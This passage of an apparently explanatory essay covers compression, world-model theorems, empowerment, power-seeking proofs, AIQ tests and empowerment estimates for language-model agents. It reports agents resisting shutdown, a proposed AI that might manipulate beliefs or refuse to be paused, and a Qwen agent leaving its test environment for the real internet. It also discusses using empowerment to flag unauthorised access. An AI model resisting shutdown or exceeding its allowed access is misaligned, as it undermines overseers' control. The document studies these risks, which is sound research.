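Some of this drop may be statistical, because Huang and colleagues compared models of very different strength, and correlations usually shrink when the models compared are more alike. Post-training also changes the prediction task. Huang and colleagues explain that a fine-tuned model predicts answers to requests, not arbitrary text, so predicting plain text is no longer a fair test of it.

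Overconfidence could be another reason. Lowering a language model's temperature setting makes it more confident in the tokens it already favours, without changing how it ranks them. When Yuan and colleagues lowered the temperature of Qwen3-8B-Base from 1 to 0.7, its log loss rose from 2.87 to 3.17 bits per token, although its first choice at every point stayed the same. A higher log loss therefore doesn't have to mean that a model has lost knowledge.

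Hutter's side can still reasonably argue that prediction produces most of the ability and reinforcement learning teaches the model to use it. Huang and colleagues mention a common belief that models acquire their intelligence before post-training. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a base model's log loss was a reliable guide to its performance after fine-tuning. The strong correlation may therefore hold between how well a base model predicts and how well it later performs, but it does not hold when we measure both after post-training.

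### What an agent's choices reveal

The opposite question is whether an agent can act well without predicting. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to it directly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that agents cannot achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals this way.

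They assume a world with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. The rules never change, the agent has at least two actions, and it can get from any state to any other. Someone gives the agent a goal, such as reaching certain states in a certain order or completing either of two such sequences. For every goal with up to $n$ stages, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues then show how to work out the world's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

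$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which it pursues. For example, suppose the agent will press a button 50 times, and each press may light a lamp. The agent can bet that the lamp will light at most $k$ times, or more than $k$ times. We repeat the offer with different values of $k$. If a good agent switches from "more" at $k = 14$ to "at most" at $k = 15$, the probability that a press lights the lamp is about 15 in 50, or 0.3. The agent never stated this probability, but it needed equivalent information to choose well.

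For an event with a probability of one half, an agent that is optimal for goals of up to 51 stages reveals the probability to within 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best agent, the error can be up to 0.14. This limit shrinks as goals get longer, so even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it keeps the same success rate on long enough goals. For a rare event with a probability of 0.01, the optimal agent's error can be up to 0.02, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

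An agent that cares only about the next step doesn't need a model in this sense. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful about the size of any transition probability can be inferred even from its optimal choices. To light the lamp on the next press, the agent only needs to know which button is most likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.5. Answering a multiple-choice question likewise requires only ranking the options correctly.

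An agent's world model can be recovered even when the agent doesn't meet the theorem's strict success requirement. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of their method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to worlds that an agent can only partly observe. It also shows that the theorem holds for less general agents, because its proof uses only goals built from two different subgoals.

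The result doesn't quite apply to Υ. Richens and colleagues consider one environment and many goals that the agent knows, whereas Υ covers many environments in which the agent must find out what earns reward. They cite an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that is closer to Υ. It shows that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

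Richens and colleagues prove only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. They note that an agent may have learned a good model and still fail at its goals because it plans badly.

### Accurate orbits without gravity

An agent may also predict well and still lack the knowledge it needs for a new task. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately in the seventeenth century, but his ellipses did not explain why the planets moved that way. Isaac Newton's laws explained the ellipses and applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would make the same advance from describing orbits to explaining them.

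Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on the planets' positions, about 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, the model accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force acting on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. A model that had learned the law should have needed few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly.

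They also searched for the formula that best fitted the model's predictions of the force's strength in each of five samples of solar systems. Each sample gave a different formula, and none made physical sense. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. A planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so the model could infer little about that mass from the positions, while the comparison model received it directly. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the model could have worked out from the coordinates. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the reason for the failure as unclear and investigates it further. Vafa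 and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict moves in the board game Othello, and about 90% of the models' top choices were legal. When they trained a model to reconstruct the board as well, it often got the pieces wrong but the set of legal moves right. Different boards can allow the same next moves, so training a model only to predict the next move does little to make it distinguish between them. A player who wants to win has reason to distinguish between them, because the final score depends on who owns each piece.

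A perfect predictor would eventually have to distinguish these boards, since they can lead to different moves later in the game. Hutter's side can therefore say that the models didn't predict well enough, or that their data covered too little of the world. A compressor that also had to encode measurements of gravity would save space by storing Newton's law once. *SuperARC* makes a related distinction between finding the short program that generates some data and finding statistical patterns in it. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues asked language models for formulas that would generate number sequences, and the models often just repeated the complex ones. Those models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others that are now old.

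This defence protects the ideal of perfect compression but makes actual compression scores less informative. The orbit model was already more than 99.99% accurate, so learning the right law could have improved its predictions only slightly, yet it would have let the model calculate forces correctly.

### From acting to predicting, and back

An agent that achieves many goals over many steps must have some ability to predict, at least under the assumptions of Richens and colleagues, but it need not be able to compress everything it sees. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. A robot that carries cups has to predict when a cup will fall, but it can ignore the pattern on the cup, even if the pattern accounts for most of the bits in its camera image. This is why a post-trained language model can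 become more capable while its log loss on plain text gets worse. The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires the model to predict the consequences of its actions, and plain text may be a poor test of that.

Good prediction is enough for achieving goals only if the predictions also cover what would happen if the agent did things that nobody did in the data. The agent also needs a goal and enough computing power to find an action that achieves it. Hutter says that with a complete model and unlimited computing power, an agent can find the best actions by solving Bellman's equation. The orbit model and somebody facing the 600-digit lock can both have almost perfect prediction scores, but the model lacked part of the knowledge it needed, and the person has all the knowledge but cannot do the search.

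## Whether keeping options open is an end or a means

An agent with a good model of the world still needs a goal before it can choose an action. Wissner-Gross thinks the drive to keep many futures open can supply one. "It actually self-determines what its own objective is," he told Inside Science about his simulation software, Entropica. To an agent that maximises reward, however, an open option is worth only what the agent expects to gain by using it, which may be nothing.

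Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with four doors, each leading to a room it can never leave. In one room the agent gets a reward of 1 per step, and in the others it gets nothing. The agent doesn't know which room has the reward, but after 30 steps a sign will light up above the door to that room.

With 100 steps left, an agent that enters a room at random earns 25 on average, while one that waits for the sign earns 70. Waiting is better whenever more than 40 steps remain. Once the sign lights up, the agent should go in at once, because it loses a reward of 1 for every further step in the hallway. If no sign were coming, it should pick a room immediately, because keeping its options open would not help it choose.

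An agent that maximises empowerment, the most information its actions can carry about where it ends up, instead stays in the hallway forever and earns nothing, with or without the sign. From the hallway it can reach five places, counting the hallway itself, which gives an empowerment of 2.32 bits. From inside a room it can reach only one place, which gives 0 bits.

### Why different goals can call for the same behaviour

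Before the sign lights up, waiting is the best plan whichever room has the reward. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) credits Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom with the best-known general version of this idea. Their hypothesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Proposed examples include staying alive, acquiring resources and information, and keeping options open. Staying alive, for instance, is useful both to an agent that has to fetch coffee and to one that has to make paperclips, because each will fail if it is destroyed first.

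The same reasoning applies to a designer who doesn't yet know what an agent will have to do. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) describes empowerment as a proxy for preparedness, because an empowered agent can reliably reach many states, whatever its goal is. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) recommends empowerment as an internal reward for agents that are still learning. Seeking novelty or information alone does not seem to teach an agent enough about how to act. Seeking empowerment directs it to relations whose outcomes it can control, "whether or not those outcomes are rewarded", which helps it build a causal model of its world.

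An agent built this way has a drive to keep its options open as an end in itself, which its designer uses as a means. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that natural selection could have done something similar. The drive can therefore be useful even if options have no value in themselves. But a designer who gave this drive to the agent in the hallway would also need a way to override it once the sign lit up.

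### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove formal versions of the hypothesis. They consider a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, where a reward function gives each state a number. They ask which actions are best for most reward functions.

In a simplified version of their example, an agent reaches a fork where the left path leads to one room and the right path leads to a choice of two. The agent stays permanently in whichever room it enters and acts to maximize its long-run average reward. If the rooms give rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, there are six possible reward functions.

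| Left room | First right room | Second right room | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Right |

Going right is best in four cases and going left in two. If we swap the rewards of the left room and the first right room, each case that favours left becomes a case that favours right.

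Turner and colleagues use swaps like this in their proof. Suppose the futures that follow one action contain a copy of the futures that follow another, with different states arranged in the same pattern. Each reward function that favours the smaller set then has a partner that favours the larger one. So across all rearrangements of any reward function, the larger set is better at least as often as it is worse. One version of the theorem holds for any discount rate but requires a copy of the complete futures. Another covers agents that maximise average reward and compares only the cycles of states in which they can end up, so it applies to many more environments.

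The second version also covers shutdown. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state permanently, as if it had entered the left room. If it could instead settle in any of 99 other states, and all 100 had different rewards, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the rearrangements of those rewards. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost ends in a single "game over" state, while one that survives can reach thousands of others. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's own score.

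Turner and colleagues define *power* as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of a state $s$ is the average, over a distribution of reward functions $R$, of how well the best policy can do from there:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $V_R^*$ is the greatest total discounted reward the agent can expect, starting from $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

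If every state's reward is a separate random number between 0 and 1, a shut-down agent has a power of 1/2, and one that can settle in either of two rooms has a power of 2/3. With $n$ rooms, power is $n/(n+1)$, so going from one room to two adds 0.17, but going from eight to sixteen adds only 0.05. Empowerment rises by 1 bit in both cases. An agent that wants options for the sake of reward therefore soon gains little from having more of them, while one that wants options for their own sake gains the same amount from every doubling.

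Turner and colleagues' agents also give up their options in the end. If an agent can walk back and forth between the two rooms on the right, doing so is never strictly better than staying in whichever room gives more reward. An optimal agent therefore heads for the larger set of rooms and then settles in one. An agent that maximises the variety of its own actions, like those of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, would keep moving.

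### How much the count can predict

The theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds whose state the agent can fully observe. Few learned policies are optimal outside small problems. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the power-seeking result to nearly optimal policies. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely but do not prove this.

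"Most" here means most rearrangements of a reward function, all counted equally, but designers do not choose rewards at random. They usually want an agent to finish something. A chess programmer, for example, would reward checkmate, which ends the game, yet that reward counts as only one arrangement among a vast number. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

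The best route may not pass through the states with the most power, even where most agents end up with more options. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because power averages how much reward an agent can get, whereas their count of reward functions only considers which action gets more. An action that is slightly worse under most reward functions but far better under a few can therefore lead to more power, even though most agents should not take it.

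Tarsney avoids some of these restrictions by using decision trees, in which an agent makes a finite series of choices and then receives one of several outcomes. The agent can value the outcomes in any way, and its goals need not be rewards that add up over time. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities over outcomes that it can bring about.

Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose one option over another if the first lets it do everything the second would, and more. If the first option extends the agent's abilities in every direction, almost every agent will choose it and will run at least a small risk to do so. With some idealisation, staying alive extends an agent's abilities in this way, since an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing. Free information never reduces an agent's abilities, because the agent can ignore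 it.

These proofs are short, and Tarsney quotes the philosopher Gallow's objection that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition. The difficult cases are choices that open some possibilities and close others. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two offers. The first lets it remove one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

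| Agent | Value of removing one outcome | Value of raising one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that is easy to please takes the first offer to guard against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please takes the second. Both offers contain four choices, so we cannot predict which one an unknown agent will prefer by counting options. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict this in every case without further information about agents' goals. Keeping options open therefore looks like a reliable means only when one choice clearly leaves more options open than the other.

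### When success closes options

Wissner-Gross says an ape uses a stick to reach food because a well-fed ape can do more later. In their *New Yorker* review, reproduced in the blog post *“Causal entropic forces,” that drives a physical system toward a state* (2014), Marcus and Davis reply that apes prefer grapes to cucumbers and, when offered both, take the grapes rather than wait forever to keep the choice open.

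The future value of a full stomach can explain why the ape eats something, but not why it prefers grapes if cucumbers would leave it just as free afterwards. One could reply that grapes contain more sugar and so give the ape more energy for later. Marcus and Davis object to this kind of reply because it requires a new account of what counts as an option for each situation.

Their other example is marriage. People who marry deliberately restrict what they can do, and nobody thinks this makes them irrational. Some marriages may be bottlenecks in Wissner-Gross's sense that lead to more options later, but people may also marry because they want to spend their lives with a particular person, even if staying single would leave more futures open.

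Finishing a task often reduces the options that remain, as checkmate does in chess. A program that scores moves only by how many continuations they leave on the board gives checkmate the lowest score, and may even avoid capturing the opponent's queen because the capture removes many continuations.

Despite this objection, the drive to keep options open may still be useful. A player who doesn't yet know how to win may do well to keep the pieces mobile and avoid traps. The drive fails when the player sees a winning move and has to choose between winning and continuing the game.

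### Looking further ahead

An agent with a discount factor of 0 cares only about the next reward. Turner and colleagues note that if all states have the same distribution of rewards, such an agent is equally likely to go either way at their fork. The extra choice of rooms on the right comes too late to affect its decision.

Giving more weight to future rewards can justify a longer delay to reach a larger set of options. Suppose an agent can enter one room immediately or walk down a corridor to a choice of nine. The rooms' rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent will learn the nine rewards before choosing among them. The corridor gives no reward. The single room is worth 0.5 per step on average, and the best of the nine is worth 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, the corridor is worth taking if it delays the agent by at most five steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the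 limit is 58 steps. An agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future will accept any finite delay.

A longer horizon also lets an option-keeper accept some commitments, such as entering the tunnel in the three-door world. But it never gives the agent in the hallway a reason to enter a room, since no new choices appear inside.

Deadlines produce another difference. An agent maximising reward over 100 steps has less reason to keep its options open as the end approaches, because it is running out of time to use them. Wissner-Gross and Freer's formula measures the horizon τ from the present, so the horizon moves forward with the agent. An agent that follows this formula with a horizon of ten steps still looks ten steps ahead on its last step, so it always has a reason to put off using the options it has kept.

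### Does universal AI maximise empowerment?

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) claim that an ideal reward maximiser also maximises its options. If they are right, an ideal agent would behave the same way under either view, and the agent in the hallway should not lose empowerment by collecting its reward.

Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. It predicts them with a weighted mixture of policies, ζ. AIXI's optimal policy is π\*. For a sequence $z$ of the next $k$ actions and the history $h'$ that results, Hayashi and Takahashi derive

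$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{\zeta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_i^*\,\|\,\zeta_i\big)\right] + I(z;h').$$

Hayashi and Takahashi call $\mathcal{E}$ the *variational empowerment*, an estimate of empowerment that a learning agent can improve. In the first term, the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the extra log loss from using ζ to forecast the optimal policy's actions. It is never negative and is zero when the two policies agree. The second term is the mutual information between the agent's actions and their results, which they identify with empowerment.

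As Self-AIXI learns, ζ approaches π\* and the divergence falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi infer that $\mathcal{E}$ is then at its maximum, and that AIXI therefore "emerges as an agent that maximizes empowerment". But the equation implies only that $\mathcal{E}$ equals $I$ when the divergence is zero, whatever the value of $I$. If the divergence falls from 1.5 bits to zero, $\mathcal{E}$ rises from 0.5 to 2 bits when $I$ is 2 bits, and from −1.5 bits to zero when $I$ is zero. In both cases $\mathcal{E}$ has become an exact estimate of $I$, but the agent has no more control than before.

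In the hallway, AIXI enters the room with the reward once the sign lights up. Self-AIXI can learn to predict this choice perfectly, which brings its divergence to zero. But its empowerment falls from 2.32 bits to zero when it goes through the door, because from then on it can reach only one place. An agent that really maximised the second term would have stayed outside.

Hayashi and Takahashi connect the two terms by saying that maximising reward often requires the agent to be in states where it can maintain or expand its control. This repeats the instrumental convergence argument and has the same exceptions.

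Another weakness of Hayashi and Takahashi's derivation is that it can give 0 bits for an agent that has complete control over where it goes. Mutual information compares the probability of the actions before we see their results with the probability afterwards. Suppose four buttons lead to four different rooms with equal rewards, and an agent presses each button equally often. Before we see which room it reaches, each button has a probability of 1/4. Afterwards we know which button it pressed, so that button has a probability of 1, and the mutual information is 2 bits. Hayashi and Takahashi replace the second probability with the one that the policy gives to the action, which is still 1/4, so their result is 0 bits.

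The divergence may not fall to zero either. The convergence result they cite shows that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches the optimum, but if two actions earn the same reward, Self-AIXI can match AIXI's reward without choosing the same actions.

Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments, and there appears to be no published reply to their paper. Their claim would be easy to test in a small world like the hallway by recording an agent's reward, divergence and empowerment separately as it learns.

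They also describe an agent choosing between two regions that offer the same short-term reward but different amounts of control. They say an agent interested only in reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment would choose the region with more control because it may discover valuable strategies there. But an agent that plans beyond the short term would count the later rewards from those strategies, so it could choose the same region purely as a means to reward.

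### Power-seeking as a danger

An agent that keeps its options open, whatever its reason, may resist people who want to close them. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from switching them off if they could. They also conjecture that agents that plan for the long term would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

How much this matters depends partly on how much power is available. Tarsney argues that the chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome at little effort, would tempt most agents, except those that already expect a very good outcome or stand to lose a lot by trying to get it. In a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and nobody can gain near-absolute power, convergence may be of little use for predicting what agents do. He also notes that one agent's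 power need not reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would give way to any suggestion, each has the power to choose the toppings. Conflict arises when they want different things and will not give way.

In an article by Sarah Vukalovic, Wissner-Gross makes a stronger claim than either paper, describing the urge to control all possible futures as more fundamental than intelligence. If this were true, a designer could not simply remove the drive for control and keep the intelligence. However, Wissner-Gross's formula does not quite measure control, because path entropy can also be high when random events determine the outcome.

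When io9 asked Wissner-Gross whether a superintelligence built on his principle would be friendly, he said there was no universal answer yet. He gave the example of automated trading systems, which compete for scarce resources and seem indifferent to the human economy. He added that such agents should cooperate whenever cooperation gives them more possible futures, as the two discs in his puzzle did. He also thought an AI able to rewrite itself might become steadily better at maximising its future possibilities.

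Hayashi and Takahashi likewise argue that the desire for power can be intrinsic, and could arise even in an AI scientist motivated only by curiosity. This concern does not depend on their theorem, because engineers already give agents empowerment as an internal reward. An agent that wants power only as a means will stop seeking it when the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, or when its task is complete and it has nothing left to protect. An agent rewarded for empowerment itself has no such stopping point, so its designers would have to weigh that reward against others or switch it off.

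Some researchers want machines to keep people's options open instead of their own. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI that increases people's ability to attain a wide range of goals. The AI does not need to know which goals people have, which preserves the main attraction of Wissner-Gross and Freer's idea. A later paper on the approach, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), finds many desirable incentives but also some troubling ones. The AI might manipulate what people believe, and it might sometimes refuse to let them destroy or even pause it. An AI that can increase human power only while it is running has a reason to keep running, even if it was built to protect people's options rather than its own.

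## What has been measured on real AI systems, and what it says about progress toward general intelligence

Prediction is the only one of the three proposals that can be used to score a real system directly, because anyone can measure the size of a compressed file. Legg and Hutter's measure, Υ, is an infinite sum with weights that no program can compute, and causal path entropy measures a state rather than the agent in it. To test real systems, researchers have had to replace parts of these definitions with something a computer can run.

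Ordinary intelligence tests were not an alternative, because simple algorithms could score about as well as a person on IQ tests. Sanghi and Dowe wrote some that did in 2003, according to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011).

### Random programs as test worlds

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned Υ into a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. The test draws random bits until they form a complete program, and that program becomes the environment. The agent interacts with it for a fixed number of cycles while the test records the reward. After $N$ programs, the score is

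$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat V^{\pi}_{p_i},$$

where $\hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}$ is the reward that agent $\pi$ earned in its trial with program $p_i$. The formula needs no weights. A program of $\ell$ bits has a probability of $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs already turn up more often.

The programs are written in BF, a language with eight commands that move along a tape, change the number in a cell, read input, write output and loop. Legg and Veness added a command that writes a random symbol. In each cycle, the program can read the agent's recent actions, and it outputs a reward and an observation.

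The program `,..` reads one action and writes it twice, first as the reward and then as the observation. With five symbols, the agent can choose any number from 0 to 4, which the test rescales to a reward between −100 and +100, so it should always choose 4. If the eight commands, the random command and the end marker are equally likely, this program comes up on average once in 10,000 draws, and the longer program `,,..` once in 100,000. The longer program reads a second action over the first, so if the tape lists the latest action first, each reward depends on what the agent did one cycle earlier. An agent that credits each reward to its latest action will therefore credit the wrong action.

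An extra bit at the start of each program determines whether its rewards change sign, and the test runs every program both ways. A program that always gives a reward of +100 is therefore also run with a reward of −100, and the two runs together add nothing to any agent's score. An agent that acts at random scores zero overall.

| | Υ | AIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | All computable ones that respect the reward limit | A random sample, without programs that exceed 1,000 steps in a cycle |
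| Weight of an environment | Set by its shortest program | The chance of drawing any program that produces it |
| Rewards | Total of at most 1 | Between −100 and +100 in every cycle |
| Time | Unlimited | A fixed number of cycles |
| Reference machine | Left open | BF with small changes |

The step limit is necessary because no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. It excludes worlds that take a lot of computing, but about 90% of the programs stay within it. Fixing the number of cycles means choosing a horizon, which Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid. Legg and Veness also considered discounting later rewards, but that would give the least weight to the later cycles, when an agent has usually learned the most.

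### What the agents scored

Legg and Veness tested six agents. Random picks actions at random. Freq tracks the average reward for each action and ignores its observations. Q(0) is a basic form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action after each observation. Q(λ) also passes credit back to earlier actions, and HLQ(λ) sets its learning rate automatically. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a predictive model and sampling possible futures from it.

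Each test used 10,000 samples for every agent except MC-AIXI, which was much slower. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as expected, with Random lowest, followed by Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. In shorter trials, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complex model takes longer to learn. More search consistently raised MC-AIXI's score, but a longer context seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of 8.

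The original scores appear only in a graph, but a replication in Vadinský's *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (2016) gives numbers for 840 configurations of MC-AIXI, each run for 100,000 cycles. The configurations averaged 47.5 on a scale where random play scores 0 and earning the maximum reward in every cycle would score 100. Those that planned only one step ahead averaged 39.8, and those that planned two to five steps ahead averaged 49.5. This fits Legg and Hutter's argument that an agent that considers only the next reward misses regularities that a planner can use.

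Vadinský's best results for the four simpler learning agents were within 1.4 points of the originals. For MC-AIXI, his score was 3.5 points higher than the original in trials of 1,000 cycles and 4.3 points lower in trials of 100,000, possibly because he did not know the original settings. The agents ranked in the same order.

Legg and Veness tried reference machines with 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5 and found qualitatively the same results. In Vadinský's experiments, however, the order of the agents changed, and every agent except Freq scored lower as the number of possible actions grew. MC-AIXI's score fell the most. Vadinský suggests that he may have tuned the agents too closely to the five-symbol version. Even so, the ranking changed without a perverse reference machine of the kind Hibbard or Leike and Hutter describe.

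In the published replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, Vadinský (2018) judges the test reliable but sensitive to its settings. He also notes that the differences between agents are small, perhaps because the test is not complex enough. A score of 50 is hard to interpret because nobody knows the highest achievable score. It is below 100, since some programs ignore the agent's actions.

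Despite such limits, *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) called AIQ the most suitable candidate available at the time for a practical test. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) used it to compare Q-learning with two deep reinforcement learning methods, VPG and PPO. All three reached similar maximum scores given enough training, but their scores differed greatly after short training, with PPO ahead of VPG. None of these studies tested a language model.

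### Other ways to sample worlds

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, began building tests from algorithmic information theory before Legg and Hutter published Υ. In his C-test, written with Minaya-Collado in 1998, the test-taker continues sequences generated by short programs. Unlike AIQ, the C-test involves calculating the complexity of each sequence, which takes a lot of computation. Legg and Veness report that finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs. They also consider the C-test incomplete because its sequences do not respond to the agent's actions, so the agent never has to explore.

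In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive "anytime" test that gives a score whenever it is stopped. According to the forum post *AIXI-style IQ tests*, the test starts with simple programs and moves to harder ones. It leaves out random worlds and worlds where the agent can die, and has rules to stop an agent from failing hard tests on purpose to get easy ones. In *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (2012), Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say their wider project aims to produce a formal test that a broad range of subjects can take.

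A 2011 experiment from this group gave people and a simple Q-learning program the same small worlds, with three, six or nine states. The people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect this is because the worlds had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people. AIQ could have the same problem, since Legg and Veness found many of its environments incomprehensible once the programs reached 30 symbols.

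Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed sampling from games instead, because people already find them meaningful. They would replace Kolmogorov complexity with

$$K(\mu) = \ell(\mu) + \log \tau(\mu),$$

where $\ell(\mu)$ is the length of the game's description and $\tau(\mu)$ is the time needed to run it once. With base-2 logarithms, a game that takes 1,024 times as long to run counts as ten bits more complex. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, a computer can calculate this number.

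The proposal by Schaul and colleagues also limits the agent's time and splits it into a learning phase, in which rewards do not count, and a scored phase, in which they do. The agent decides when to switch. An agent that needs thousands of practice games can then be compared on the same scale with one that works out its moves by reasoning. The score averages reward over completed games so that an agent cannot do well by playing badly but very fast. Schaul and colleagues offered this as a sketch and did not give scores for any agents.

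### The empowerment of language-model agents

Researchers have more recently applied the idea of open options to language models. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure what they call *effective empowerment*:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,I(A; S_* \mid s)\,\big].$$

This is the information that an agent's action $A$ carries about a randomly chosen later state $S_*$, averaged over the states $s$ the agent visits. Ordinary empowerment is calculated using the best possible way of choosing actions. This version uses the agent's actual behaviour, so it scores the agent rather than the state it is in.

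Suppose an agent at a junction can press one of four buttons, each leading to a different room, and people request each room equally often. An agent that always goes to the requested room and stays there has 2 bits of effective empowerment at the junction. An agent that ignores the requests and always picks the same room has 0 bits. An agent that keeps pressing buttons at random has 2 bits measured one step ahead but 0 bits measured two steps ahead, because its second press erases the effect of the first. Looking further ahead therefore helps distinguish control from aimless movement.

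A language model's states are pieces of text, and two different sentences may describe the same situation, so counting each sentence as a separate state gives poor estimates. Song and colleagues instead convert each observation and action into a list of numbers and train a neural network to pick the true later observation out of a set that includes false ones. They compare how well the network does when it is given the agent's action and when it is not. The improvement estimates how much information the action carries about the later observation. The estimator does not use the agent's goals or rewards.

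Two text games, a grid and the Tower of Hanoi, were small enough for the researchers to calculate the true values directly. The rank correlation between the estimates and these values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. When the researchers reworded the observations, the typical error on the grid was 0.302 bits for direct counting and 0.048 bits for the new method.

The agents with more empowerment also tended to earn more reward. In the Tower of Hanoi, removing the instruction to reason step by step cut empowerment from 0.29 to 0.09 bits, and performance fell too. Song and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on WebArena, a collection of realistic websites. On three of the four sites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, though with only four models. The fourth site, a shop, showed no clear relationship. Agents there had to reason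 about prices, and navigation was not the main difficulty. Pooling all four sites reduced the correlation to 0.39.

Two other failures show that an agent can influence what it observes without being good at its task. On the Reddit site, Qwen left the test environment for the real internet in 40% of its runs, which raised its empowerment but did not help with the task. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, small Qwen models invented many invalid commands and received many different error messages in reply. Their empowerment was high because their actions determined what they saw next. In the retail part of the test, where no model passed more than 7% of tasks, the weakest models had the highest empowerment. In the airline part, where pass rates were around 30%, empowerment rose with model size from 0.59 to 0.74.

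Empowerment may be more useful for spotting particular actions than for ranking models. In one experiment, the agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could use a shop's administration pages. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. True empowerment cannot be negative, but this estimate can. The estimator was not given the information that logging in mattered, so a similar method could help people notice when an agent gains access it was not meant to have.

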